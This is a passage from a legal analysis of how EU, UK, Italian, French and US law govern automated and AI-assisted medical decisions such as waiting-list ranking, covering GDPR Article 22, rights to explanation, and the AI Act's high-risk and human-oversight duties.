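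SCHUFA's argument would usually make little difference to the patient if a supplier of hospital software raised it, because such suppliers typically process data on the hospital's instructions. The hospital therefore remains the controller and is responsible for both the score and the appointment letter. The ruling matters more for a company that scores referrals for its own purposes and sells the scores to many hospitals.

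Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a hospital also can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the machine's results without influencing them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls this quasi-automation. The authorities want oversight by a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

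The SCHUFA judgment makes the boundary harder to draw. The lender's staff could presumably have granted a loan despite a bad score, but the Court focused on how far the score determined the result. If a court applied that reasoning to a hospital, a cardiologist who carefully read every file but nearly always agreed with the software might also be "drawing strongly" on it.

Suppose the cardiologist at the heart clinic changes 6 of the 210 places. A regulator can't tell from the override rate alone whether the cardiologist barely looked or the software was right about the other 204. Better evidence would be the time spent on each file and whether the cardiologist opened the referral letters. The hospital could also insert a few deliberately wrong rankings and see whether the cardiologist catches them before any letters go out.

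The last part of the test is whether the decision has a legal or "similarly significant" effect on the person. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, such as the loss of a benefit. The authorities' guidelines give decisions about access to health services as an example of those with similarly significant effects. Making a breathless patient wait five months should easily qualify, but moving her appointment from 10:00 to 10:20 would not.

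Whether a decision is solely automated is judged separately for each patient. If software ranks referrals and a cardiologist reviews only the top 50, a patient ranked 187th has received a solely automated decision, even if the cardiologist reviewed those 50 carefully.

### Why the ordinary legal ground for care is not enough

Article 22(2) lists three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A public hospital usually has no contract with its patients that would require automated ranking, so it would need a law that authorises the ranking or each patient's explicit consent.

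Medical software almost always uses health data, and Article 22(4) imposes a second condition when it does. Meeting the first condition would be enough if the software used only data such as people's postcodes.

Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless one of ten grounds applies. Hospitals normally rely on Article 9(2)(h), which covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services by people bound by professional secrecy. This ground allows staff to read the woman's record and run software on it without asking for her consent to the use of her data.

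But Article 22(4) accepts only two of the ten grounds for a solely automated decision: explicit consent, under Article 9(2)(a), and a law serving a substantial public interest, under Article 9(2)(g). The ordinary ground for providing care is not one of them. The clinic may therefore use the woman's record to calculate an urgency score and show it to the cardiologist, but it needs her explicit consent or a suitable law to set her appointment from that score without a clinician's meaningful involvement.

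Article 22(4) also leaves out the ground for protecting the life of a person who can't consent. If an emergency department used software to assign intensive care beds with no clinician involved, an unconscious patient couldn't agree to that, so the hospital would need a law that meets the public interest condition.

The clinic can't avoid the rule by calling some of its data administrative. Under recital 35, health data include information collected when someone registers for care or receives it, so the record of the woman's two missed appointments is health data too. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. They aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

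A patient's consent to automated ranking has to be explicit, informed and freely given, and the patient can withdraw it at any time. A signature agreeing to heart surgery doesn't cover automated ranking. Consent isn't freely given if patients who refuse go to the bottom of the list, so the clinic needs a human-run alternative that is roughly as fast. If 30 of the 210 patients refuse, the cardiologist has to rank those 30 personally and fit them in among the other 180.

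The second route requires a law under Article 9(2)(g) that is proportionate to its aim and contains specific safeguards. A parliament might pass one for a well-tested screening programme, for example. A general statute requiring hospitals to treat patients is unlikely to be enough. Article 22(4) leaves out the ordinary ground for using health data in care, which often rests on such statutes, and leaving it out would have achieved very little if those statutes were enough.

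Even with a valid exception, the hospital has to provide safeguards. Where it relies on consent or a contract, Article 22(3) requires it to give patients at least a way to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A human can provide all of these after the decision, so the GDPR allows a hospital that has met the strict conditions for automation to automate its waiting list and have a doctor review disputed cases. According to recital 71, the safeguards should also include an explanation of the decision. The recital adds that such decisions should not concern a child, so a children's hospital would have trouble justifying a waiting list run without human involvement.

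### The dispute over a right to an explanation

For years lawyers disagreed about whether people, including patients, had a right to an explanation of an automated decision. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no such right. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but not in Article 22, whose binding safeguards list only the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

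Another possible source of a right to an explanation is Article 15(1)(h), which lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making and its "envisaged consequences". Wachter and colleagues read this as a right to learn how a system works in general, because "envisaged" refers to the future and the same phrases appear in Articles 13 and 14, which mostly concern information that a controller gives before any decision exists. On this reading, the heart clinic could comply by describing its software in a leaflet, without ever explaining why the woman was 187th.

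Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, and that it must at least help people exercise their other rights. They also doubted that explaining a system could be neatly separated from explaining a single decision, since someone who fully understands a system and knows its inputs can work out why it produced a given result.

The Court of Justice of the EU largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The case arose from her request for an explanation.

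The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment, and the firm went to court, citing trade secrets. The firm had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", but an Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The firm disclosed nothing more, and Vienna's city council refused to enforce the ruling, so CK sued again. By then the court had noticed that the information CK had received, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, which was the opposite of the actual result.

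The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the information has to make contesting possible. Wachter and colleagues' conclusion that there is no right to an explanation of individual decisions therefore no longer describes EU law well. They were correct that a recital can't create a right by itself, and the Court used recital 71 only to help interpret a binding article.

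### What the explanation has to contain

Under paragraphs 57 to 62 of the judgment, a controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, since most people couldn't follow either. The controller should find a simple way to convey the reasons or criteria behind the decision, but need not disclose the whole algorithm.

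A controller can't refuse to explain an automated decision just because the process is complex. In paragraph 61 the Court required enough information for people to understand which of their data the controller used. Its press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The summary isn't binding, but the addition fits the rest of the judgment, because a list of data alone would rarely help anyone contest a result.

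The Court also suggested a format. An Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A later section covers how to calculate such explanations. For the woman at the heart clinic, one might read:

*We used your doctor's letter, your test results and your record of appointments. The software ranked you 187th of 210. If your record had shown no missed appointments, you would have been 140th. If it had shown an abnormal heart tracing, you would have been 20th.*

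The figures are invented, but a patient could use a letter like this. It shows her that it is worth correcting a wrongly recorded appointment and asking for a heart tracing. However, the format lets the hospital choose which changes to report, and it would not help her to hear that she would have ranked higher at age 80.

The phrase "actually applied" may turn out to be the hardest part of the judgment to satisfy, because it appears to require a faithful explanation. If a second program attributed the decision to the woman's age when the network had relied on something else, the letter would be concise and easy to read, but it wouldn't describe the principles that the clinic actually applied. The Court did not say how close an approximation must be. A hospital that can't check its explanations takes a legal risk by automating the decision, and an interpretable model would reduce that risk.

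The woman may also want to check the facts about her. The Court treated this as part of the general right of access in Article 15, which covers the personal data themselves. That right can also cover a profile that a company has generated about someone, so she should be able to see her urgency score as well as her test results.

Trade secrets do not automatically override the right to an explanation. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret. A hospital can't hand over information it doesn't have, so it needs a contract that requires its software supplier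 to provide enough detail for explanations and, if necessary, for a judge.

### How much of this carries over to medicine

Articles 15 and 22 are not limited to credit decisions. A patient should have the same right to an explanation of a hospital's solely automated decision as CK had, and the hospital's supplier has no better claim to secrecy than a credit agency. If anything, the patient's case is stronger, because a delayed heart appointment matters more than being refused a cheap phone contract.

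It is much less certain when a doctor's use of software falls under Article 22. Lenders may refuse everyone who scores below a cut-off. Doctors have a professional duty to use their own judgement, they usually see facts that aren't in the record, and the software often provides only one of many pieces of evidence. A court might therefore find that doctors rarely "draw strongly" on a score in the way SCHUFA's customers did. But it might also look at how a busy clinic works and find that they often do. The Court also did not have to apply Article 22(4) to medical records in either judgment.

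Van Kolfschooten examined whether Article 22 could give patients a right to refuse automated medical decisions. Neither the traditional list of patients' rights nor the EU AI Act includes such a right. Legal scholars have severely criticised Article 22 for having little practical effect, but the SCHUFA judgment gave it more force. Van Kolfschooten proposes a "health-conformant reading" of the article that would strengthen patients' rights. A court that favoured this reading might, for example, set a higher standard for a doctor's involvement than for a bank clerk's.

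Such a reading would protect patients from nominal review, but courts would have to limit it carefully. If every doctor who relied heavily on software came under Article 22, clinics would need explicit consent or a special law for much ordinary care, including care in which the doctor had good reason to rely on the software. Courts could sensibly ask whether the doctor could realistically have noticed and corrected a wrong output, since that is the purpose of having a doctor there.

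The duty to explain in Article 15(1)(h) applies "at least" to automated decisions under Article 22. This wording leaves room for a wider duty, but the Court's ruling concerned only such decisions. A hospital that has a doctor make a real decision may therefore avoid the duty, leaving the patient without a firm right to learn how the software influenced the doctor. The next section covers the AI Act's separate rule on explanations.

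### The waiting list with two different cardiologists

In the first version of the heart clinic, the cardiologist has an hour to review 210 names and scores, about 17 seconds per patient, and clicks "approve" on all of them. In the second version, the cardiologist spends five minutes reading each referral, or 17.5 hours in total, knows how often the software is wrong, and moves patients whenever the letter justifies it.

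| Test | Cardiologist clicks "approve" | Cardiologist really decides |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Yes: her place on the list and her appointment date | Yes, the same one |
| Is it solely automated? | Almost certainly, since the click changes nothing | No, unless a court finds that the score still largely settles the result |
| Is the effect significant? | Yes: a five-month wait with possible heart disease | Yes, but Article 22 no longer applies |
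| Does an exception apply? | Only with explicit consent or an authorising law; a contract is unlikely | None needed |
| Which ground covers the health data? | Explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | The ordinary ground for providing care |
| Which safeguards does Article 22 require? | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and a way to contest the result, or the safeguards in the authorising law | None |
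| Can she demand an explanation of the logic? | Yes | Probably not under the GDPR, but she can still see her data and her score |

The first clinic is probably breaking the law. Because every decision has a doctor's name on it, the clinic may never have asked for consent, and it can't rely on the legal ground that normally covers its use of records. It could comply by asking every patient for consent, by obtaining a legal basis from the legislature, or by giving the cardiologist more time.

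The second clinic complies with Article 22 but needs more than two working days of a cardiologist's time for each list. Many hospitals will want something in between, such as having the cardiologist spend two minutes on each referral with the worrying sentences highlighted. Neither judgment sets a number of minutes, and whether the cardiologist is really making the decision depends on facts that vary between clinics and on what the cardiologist might miss when the software highlights the wrong sentences.

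### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed, but only in the same three situations as before. It would also clarify the contract exception, so that a company could call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

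The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment and credit, and that human intervention might become a formality. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, called the contract clarification the Commission's most useful change to Article 22. The dispute matters less for hospitals than for banks, because the Commission proposed to replace only the article's first two paragraphs, which would have left the limit on health data in place. A private clinic could have relied more easily on its contract with a patient, but it would still have needed her explicit consent or a public interest law before letting software alone make decisions based on her medical record.

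The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, changed their position more than once. Their first draft, from February 2026, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed this. Their May draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), rewrote the article again but restored the "right not to be subject". Barczentewicz notes that the contract clarification survived only in a recital, and that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national authorities, would have to specify criteria for decisions under Article 22. The May draft also repeated the restriction on health data.

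The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but mentions no change to Article 22. The May wording on automated decisions therefore indicates the Council's thinking but may not match its final position.

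Hospitals have to follow the existing Article 22 until the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on the new law and it takes effect. Parliament needs a position before it can negotiate with the other two, and Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects it to have one in February. Two committees, one for industry and one for civil liberties, share the work in Parliament.

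A less prominent part of the package could affect patients more. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse access requests from people who "abuse" their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. Patients often request their records for other purposes. In a 2023 case, FT (C-307/22), a patient wanted dental records to consider a claim against the dentist, and the Court held that the dentist had to provide a first copy free of charge regardless of that motive.

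The Council's May draft was narrower, requiring the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, for example by showing that the person had offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. But its examples also included using the right intending to adversely affect a court case, which a hospital might try to invoke against a patient planning to sue. The October position would also make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, though KIberblick points out that the official announcement leaves open how much easier. Without an answer to her access request, a patient can't use her right to an explanation.

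### What Britain kept for health data

The UK kept the GDPR's text, including Article 22, when it left the EU, but has since changed it further than the Council proposes to. Article 22 prohibited organisations from making significant decisions about people by software alone unless an exception applied. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, whose general rule allows such decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds, including the organisation's own legitimate interests. The organisation must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

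For health data, however, the Act keeps a prohibition. Article 22B covers any significant decision based "entirely or partly" on specially protected data, so a single line from a medical record can bring a decision under the prohibition. Software may make such a decision alone only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of the data, or if there is a substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g) and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. As in the EU, the usual legal ground for providing care is not enough.

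A British version of the heart clinic therefore gains little from the looser general rule. Its best chance of automating without consent may be the public interest condition. UK law lists the situations that can satisfy this condition. One is when a body is carrying out a function given to it by legislation and the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. A National Health Service hospital could argue that managing its waiting list is such a function. It would have to show why the public interest requires software to decide alone when a cardiologist could approve the list, and it would still need legal authority for the decision itself.

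The Act also covers nominal review. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The cardiologist with 17 seconds per patient would probably fail this test too. But the Act lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could make the test stricter or easier to pass. British courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments but don't have to follow them.

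## What do the EU's AI Act and national health laws require?

Under the GDPR, a hospital can avoid most of the rules on automated decisions by having a doctor make a real decision. The EU's AI Act, a regulation from 2024, applies whether or not a doctor decides. It sorts AI systems by risk and gives duties to the companies that make them ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers"). At the heart clinic, the software supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

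The AI Act's most important duties for patients apply only to "high-risk" systems, and hospitals don't have to follow them yet. An amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other products under Annex I. Which annex a system falls under also largely determines whether a patient can ask for an explanation.

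### How a medical device becomes high-risk

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product safety laws, including two medical ones, the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

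The heart clinic's supplier would start with the purpose of its software. A program that only books appointments isn't a medical device, but one that uses symptoms and test results to estimate how urgently someone needs a cardiologist very probably is. The supplier would then look up the device's class under the MDR, which runs from I (the lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 of the MDR puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa at least, and higher if those decisions could cause serious deterioration or death. Makers can certify most class I devices themselves, but from class IIa upwards they need a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Because the ranking software would need this outside assessment, it would be high-risk under the AI Act.

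According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI devices need a notified body and therefore become high-risk automatically.

This classification does not depend on how opaque a model is. If both are class IIa devices, an interpretable model that learned its weights from patient records is high-risk, just as a neural network is. A points-based score whose rules doctors wrote by hand is probably not an "AI system" under the Act, though it can still be a medical device.

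The definition of a safety component matters for AI inside a larger machine. Software that adjusts the dose in an infusion pump is a safety component because a malfunction could hurt the patient. Since the 2026 amendment, a feature meant only for convenience or efficiency has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that saves fuel in a household gas appliance, which is a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide.

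### Triage, public services and insurance

Annex III lists uses instead of products, and three entries under its point 5 concern health. The Commission gives examples of each on the web page *Essential Services*.

One entry, on emergencies, includes software that rates the urgency of calls to 112, the European emergency number, and software that prioritises patients in an emergency department. The Commission's hospital examples include only systems that do no clinical assessment or diagnosis. A program that orders patients by arrival time and the ambulance crew's priority code would fit these examples, but one that reads patients' heart tracings would more likely be a medical device and come under Annex I.

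Another entry covers software that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge whether people are eligible for essential public services, including healthcare. The Commission's examples include software that divides limited home-care hours among eligible people and software that checks who qualifies for a mammogram invitation. The entry does not cover software that only identifies people who need preventive care, unless someone uses its output to prioritise or exclude them.

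The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims. An insurer's software is high-risk if it helps set a patient's premium but not if it helps decide whether to pay for her operation, although the second decision may affect her health more.

Even a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if the software poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. According to the Commission, this exception covers software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on a benefit, as long as the official also reviews the relevant information in the reports. The exception never applies to medical devices or to systems that profile people.

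The heart clinic's ranking software may belong under both annexes. It is probably a device, and if the hospital is public, the woman could argue that the software also controls her access to a public health service. The hospital would reply that nobody questioned her eligibility, only her place in the queue. But the home-care example also concerns people who are already eligible, and the Commission treats timing as part of access elsewhere on the same page. Her argument is reasonable but not certain to succeed. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

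### What the maker has to provide

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and known risks to health. "When appropriate", they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. A supplier that knew its system's ranking was less accurate for rural patients would have trouble justifying leaving that out.

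The article is weaker on explanations. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the technical features that help explain an output. A supplier whose software has no such features could argue that it has nothing to describe.

The information also goes to the hospital, not the patient, so Article 13 helps the woman ranked 187th only if the cardiologist reads the instructions and acts on them.

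*Article 14* requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must enable them to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

It is unusual for a statute to name a psychological bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of doing so. One practical difficulty is that an inspector can't easily measure awareness. A supplier might print a warning on the login screen, which the cardiologist would click away every morning, or it might hide the score until the cardiologist has made an independent estimate. The second design does far more to protect the patient, but Article 14 doesn't clearly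 require it. (A later section covers the evidence on what reduces the bias.)

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, but doesn't require a person to approve each output. An automated list might therefore comply if a doctor monitors it and can stop it. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act normally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a cancer diagnosis.

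### Does the Act ban black-box models?

The EU's AI Act does not ban models whose reasoning nobody can follow. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation and, since the 2026 amendment, making sexual images of real people without their consent. The Act's rules for high-risk systems don't require an interpretable model either.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires that the hospital be able to interpret the system's *output*. Suppose the network gives the woman a score of 14%, and the instructions explain that about 14 in 100 patients with that score needed treatment within 90 days. The cardiologist can interpret that number without knowing how the network calculated it. A stricter reader of Article 13 would raise Rudin's objection that a doctor needs to know what a score already takes into account. This is a good objection, and an assessor or a court could adopt it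 for some systems. They might then demand better explanations, but that would be much less restrictive than a ban.

The Act therefore leaves much of the dispute between Rudin and London unresolved. A maker can meet the Act's requirements with a readable model, or with a black box that has good tests, clear instructions and a capable overseer.

### What the hospital has to do

*Article 26* puts duties on the deployer, here the hospital. The hospital must use the software according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think the system endangers patients, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authorities. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.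 The hospital would be responsible, for example, if a change in its computer system stopped some family doctors' letters from reaching the ranking software.

The cardiologist who has 17 seconds per patient has competence, training and formal authority, but probably not "the necessary support" that Article 26 requires. However, the article sets no minimum time and leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources, so a court would have to decide the limits of that freedom.

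The hospital must also keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for a waiting list, because a patient harmed while waiting may not see a lawyer until the following year. A careful hospital would keep the logs for as long as a patient can sue.

Under paragraph 11, deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists with decisions about them, but only if the system falls under Annex III.

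### The right to an explanation and the patients it leaves out

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

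The right in Article 86 is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because it covers any decision taken "on the basis of" the system's output, even if a human makes the decision. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc takes this to mean that the GDPR applies instead of Article 86 whenever it already entitles someone to an explanation.

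The right is also limited to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so it doesn't cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

Suppose a 52-year-old woman has a mammogram. Software marks the images as normal, a radiologist agrees after looking at them, and a year later she learns that she had a tumour. Article 86 doesn't help her, because the software is a device under Annex I. The GDPR's right to an explanation probably doesn't either, because the radiologist made a real decision. Article 26 didn't require the hospital to tell her that it used AI. She can ask for her images and her record, but neither law clearly entitles her to learn whether the software influenced the radiologist. By contrast, someone whose health insurer used AI to set a premium would have a right to an explanation.

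| Use | Why it is high-risk | Must the deployer tell the person? | Explanation under Article 86? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms with a radiologist | Medical device (Annex I) | No | No |
| Ordering emergency patients without clinical assessment | Annex III | Yes | Yes, if the effect is significant |
| Dividing public home-care hours | Annex III | Yes | Yes, if the effect is significant |
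| Setting a health insurance premium | Annex III | Yes | Yes, if the effect is significant |
| Checking a health insurance claim | Normally not high-risk | No | No |
| Ranking referrals at the heart clinic | Medical device, and arguably also Annex III | Only if Annex III applies | Only if Annex III applies |

If the purpose of Article 86 is to let people challenge decisions that harm their health, it is hard to defend leaving out the systems that diagnose them. There is a case for treating devices differently, because a notified body has examined them and a radiologist can explain a diagnosis in medical terms. But the examination took place before the patient was seen, and the radiologist's explanation may leave out the software.

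### When the duties begin

The amending law postponed the classification rules and the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 because the technical standards makers need to comply weren't ready. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on a later finding that the standards were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

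Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement doesn't mention. Artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the article's original starting date as 2 August 2026, so it appears to be in force. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't start until December 2027. A patient who asked for an explanation today might well be told that no system is legally high-risk yet.

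A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the law firm Cooley. This grace period means hospitals don't suddenly have to switch off working software, but it also gives suppliers a reason not to improve an old design, even when they should.

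### Should medical devices stay under the Act?

Device makers have campaigned against having to comply with both the AI Act and the device regulations. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that the device regulations already contain rigorous requirements for safety and performance, so adding the AI Act brings complexity and paperwork without better protection, and may delay patients' access to new technology. The industry association wanted all AI requirements for devices to go through the device regulations.

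In recital 37 of the amending law, the EU replies that the AI Act complements the device rules without duplicating them, because it addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. Makers may also include the AI checks in the risk and quality management systems they already run.

Both sides have a point. Device law already requires risk management, clinical evidence, instructions and monitoring after sale, and a small company gains nothing from describing the same risk in two files. But the industry's argument is weaker for Article 26. The device regulations mainly cover products and their makers, so a certified program can still be used by a cardiologist who has 17 seconds per patient.

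Parliament sided largely with the industry. It proposed moving all the product laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products covered by Section B, and each product law is supposed to adopt similar requirements instead. The Council wanted the AI Act and the product laws to continue to apply in parallel. The May 2026 deal moved machinery to Section B, after what MedTech Europe describes as sustained pressure from Germany, but kept medical devices in Section A.

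Device makers may get a concession. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the AI Act's requirements it will limit because another product law provides equal or better protection. It can limit the requirements in Articles 13 and 14, among others, but not those in Article 26.

The dispute has now moved to COM(2025) 1023, the Commission's separate December 2025 proposal to revise the device regulations. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, notes that it would also relax the classification rules for certain devices. That could matter just as much under the present system, because software that drops to class I normally stops being high-risk.

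By early July 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee had a draft report on the proposal, which the German industry group Pharma Deutschland welcomed in *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December. The Council must also agree to the final text, so devices remain under both laws for now.

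Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight of medical AI to trained people with authority. When machinery moved to Section B, the EU told the Commission to copy the requirements on transparency and human oversight into machinery law, together with some other articles, but not Article 26. If medical devices were also moved to Section B, the hospital's duty could disappear from EU law for most medical AI, unless the revised device regulations included it.

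### Italy leaves the decision to doctors

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, a general law on AI, has been in force since October 2025. Article 7, on healthcare, allows AI systems to support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but always leaves the decision to members of the medical profession.

Italy's rule goes further than either EU law. The GDPR lets software make a significant decision alone if the patient explicitly consents, and the AI Act might accept a system that a doctor merely monitors. In Italy, software can't take over a diagnosis even if the patient agrees and the software is more accurate than the doctor. Whether the rule covers a waiting list is less clear, because the order of appointments isn't obviously a diagnosis or a treatment. But Article 7 of the Italian law also forbids using AI to select patients or influence their access to care by discriminatory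 criteria, which clearly could apply to a waiting list.

Patients in Italy have a right to know that AI is being used, and the systems must be reliable and periodically checked and updated. Article 7 doesn't specify how closely a doctor has to examine an output, so a hospital could try to comply by having doctors simply click to approve it. The article also doesn't require the software to explain each output. Another article of the law rules out new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act, which suggests that Article 7 mainly governs how doctors and hospitals work, not how manufacturers design their products.

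### France requires explainability for users

France acted earlier, when its bioethics law of August 2021 added Article L4001-3 to the Public Health Code. The article applies when a health professional decides to use a medical device for prevention, diagnosis or care and the device has an algorithm that learned from massive amounts of data.

The professional must make sure the patient knows about the device and, where relevant, the interpretation it produced. Professionals must be told when such an algorithm is in use, and must have access to the patient data it used and the results it produced. The algorithm's designers must ensure that users can understand how it works. Under the article, a ministerial order is to specify the types of device and how professionals should use them.

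In France, the woman with the mammogram should therefore have been told at the time that software had read her images and found them normal. She wouldn't have had to suspect an error first. French law thus fills much of the gap left by Articles 26 and 86 of the AI Act, and it doesn't depend on a deadline in 2028.

The duty to explain is narrow. It is owed to users, which most naturally means the radiologist, and it concerns how the algorithm works. A designer could perhaps comply with a good general description of the system, without showing why it judged a particular image to be normal. The article also doesn't define explainability or name a method, so it is unclear whether a neural network with a heat map drawn over the X-ray would be enough. Enforcement against a manufacturer might be difficult too, because EU law generally prevents a member state from blocking the sale of a device that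 meets the European requirements.

This article of French law is written for cases where a professional has chosen to use the device, and it focuses on what that professional and the patient know about it. Unlike Italian law, it doesn't reserve the decision for a doctor.

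## Why does United States law regulate software more strictly when clinicians cannot check its reasons?

In the United States, the opacity of software can determine whether it counts as a medical device, whereas in the EU opacity doesn't affect a medical AI system's risk class. A US company may be able to sell software without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if clinicians can check the reasons for its recommendations. Otherwise, the software is a device, and the FDA can demand evidence that it is safe and works.

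The rule comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, in which Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. A trade report from the time, Citeline's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs*, describes software lobbyists as "delighted" that lawmakers were getting around the FDA. According to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, a 2018 law journal article, the FDA arguably never had authority over some of this software, and Congress was trying to end the confusion.

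### The four criteria

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers clinical decision support. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
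3. Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give that professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it when diagnosing or treating a patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency currently interprets these criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, and a maker can try to show that its product meets the statute in another way.

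Software can lose the exemption for reasons other than opacity. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, but the X-ray itself is an image, so software that reads X-rays is a device no matter how well its output is explained. One blood sugar result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyzes the stream is also a device. Software that advises patients directly fails the third criterion. These limits have little to do with whether anyone can check the software's reasons, since a radiologist can look at an X-ray and disagree with the software.

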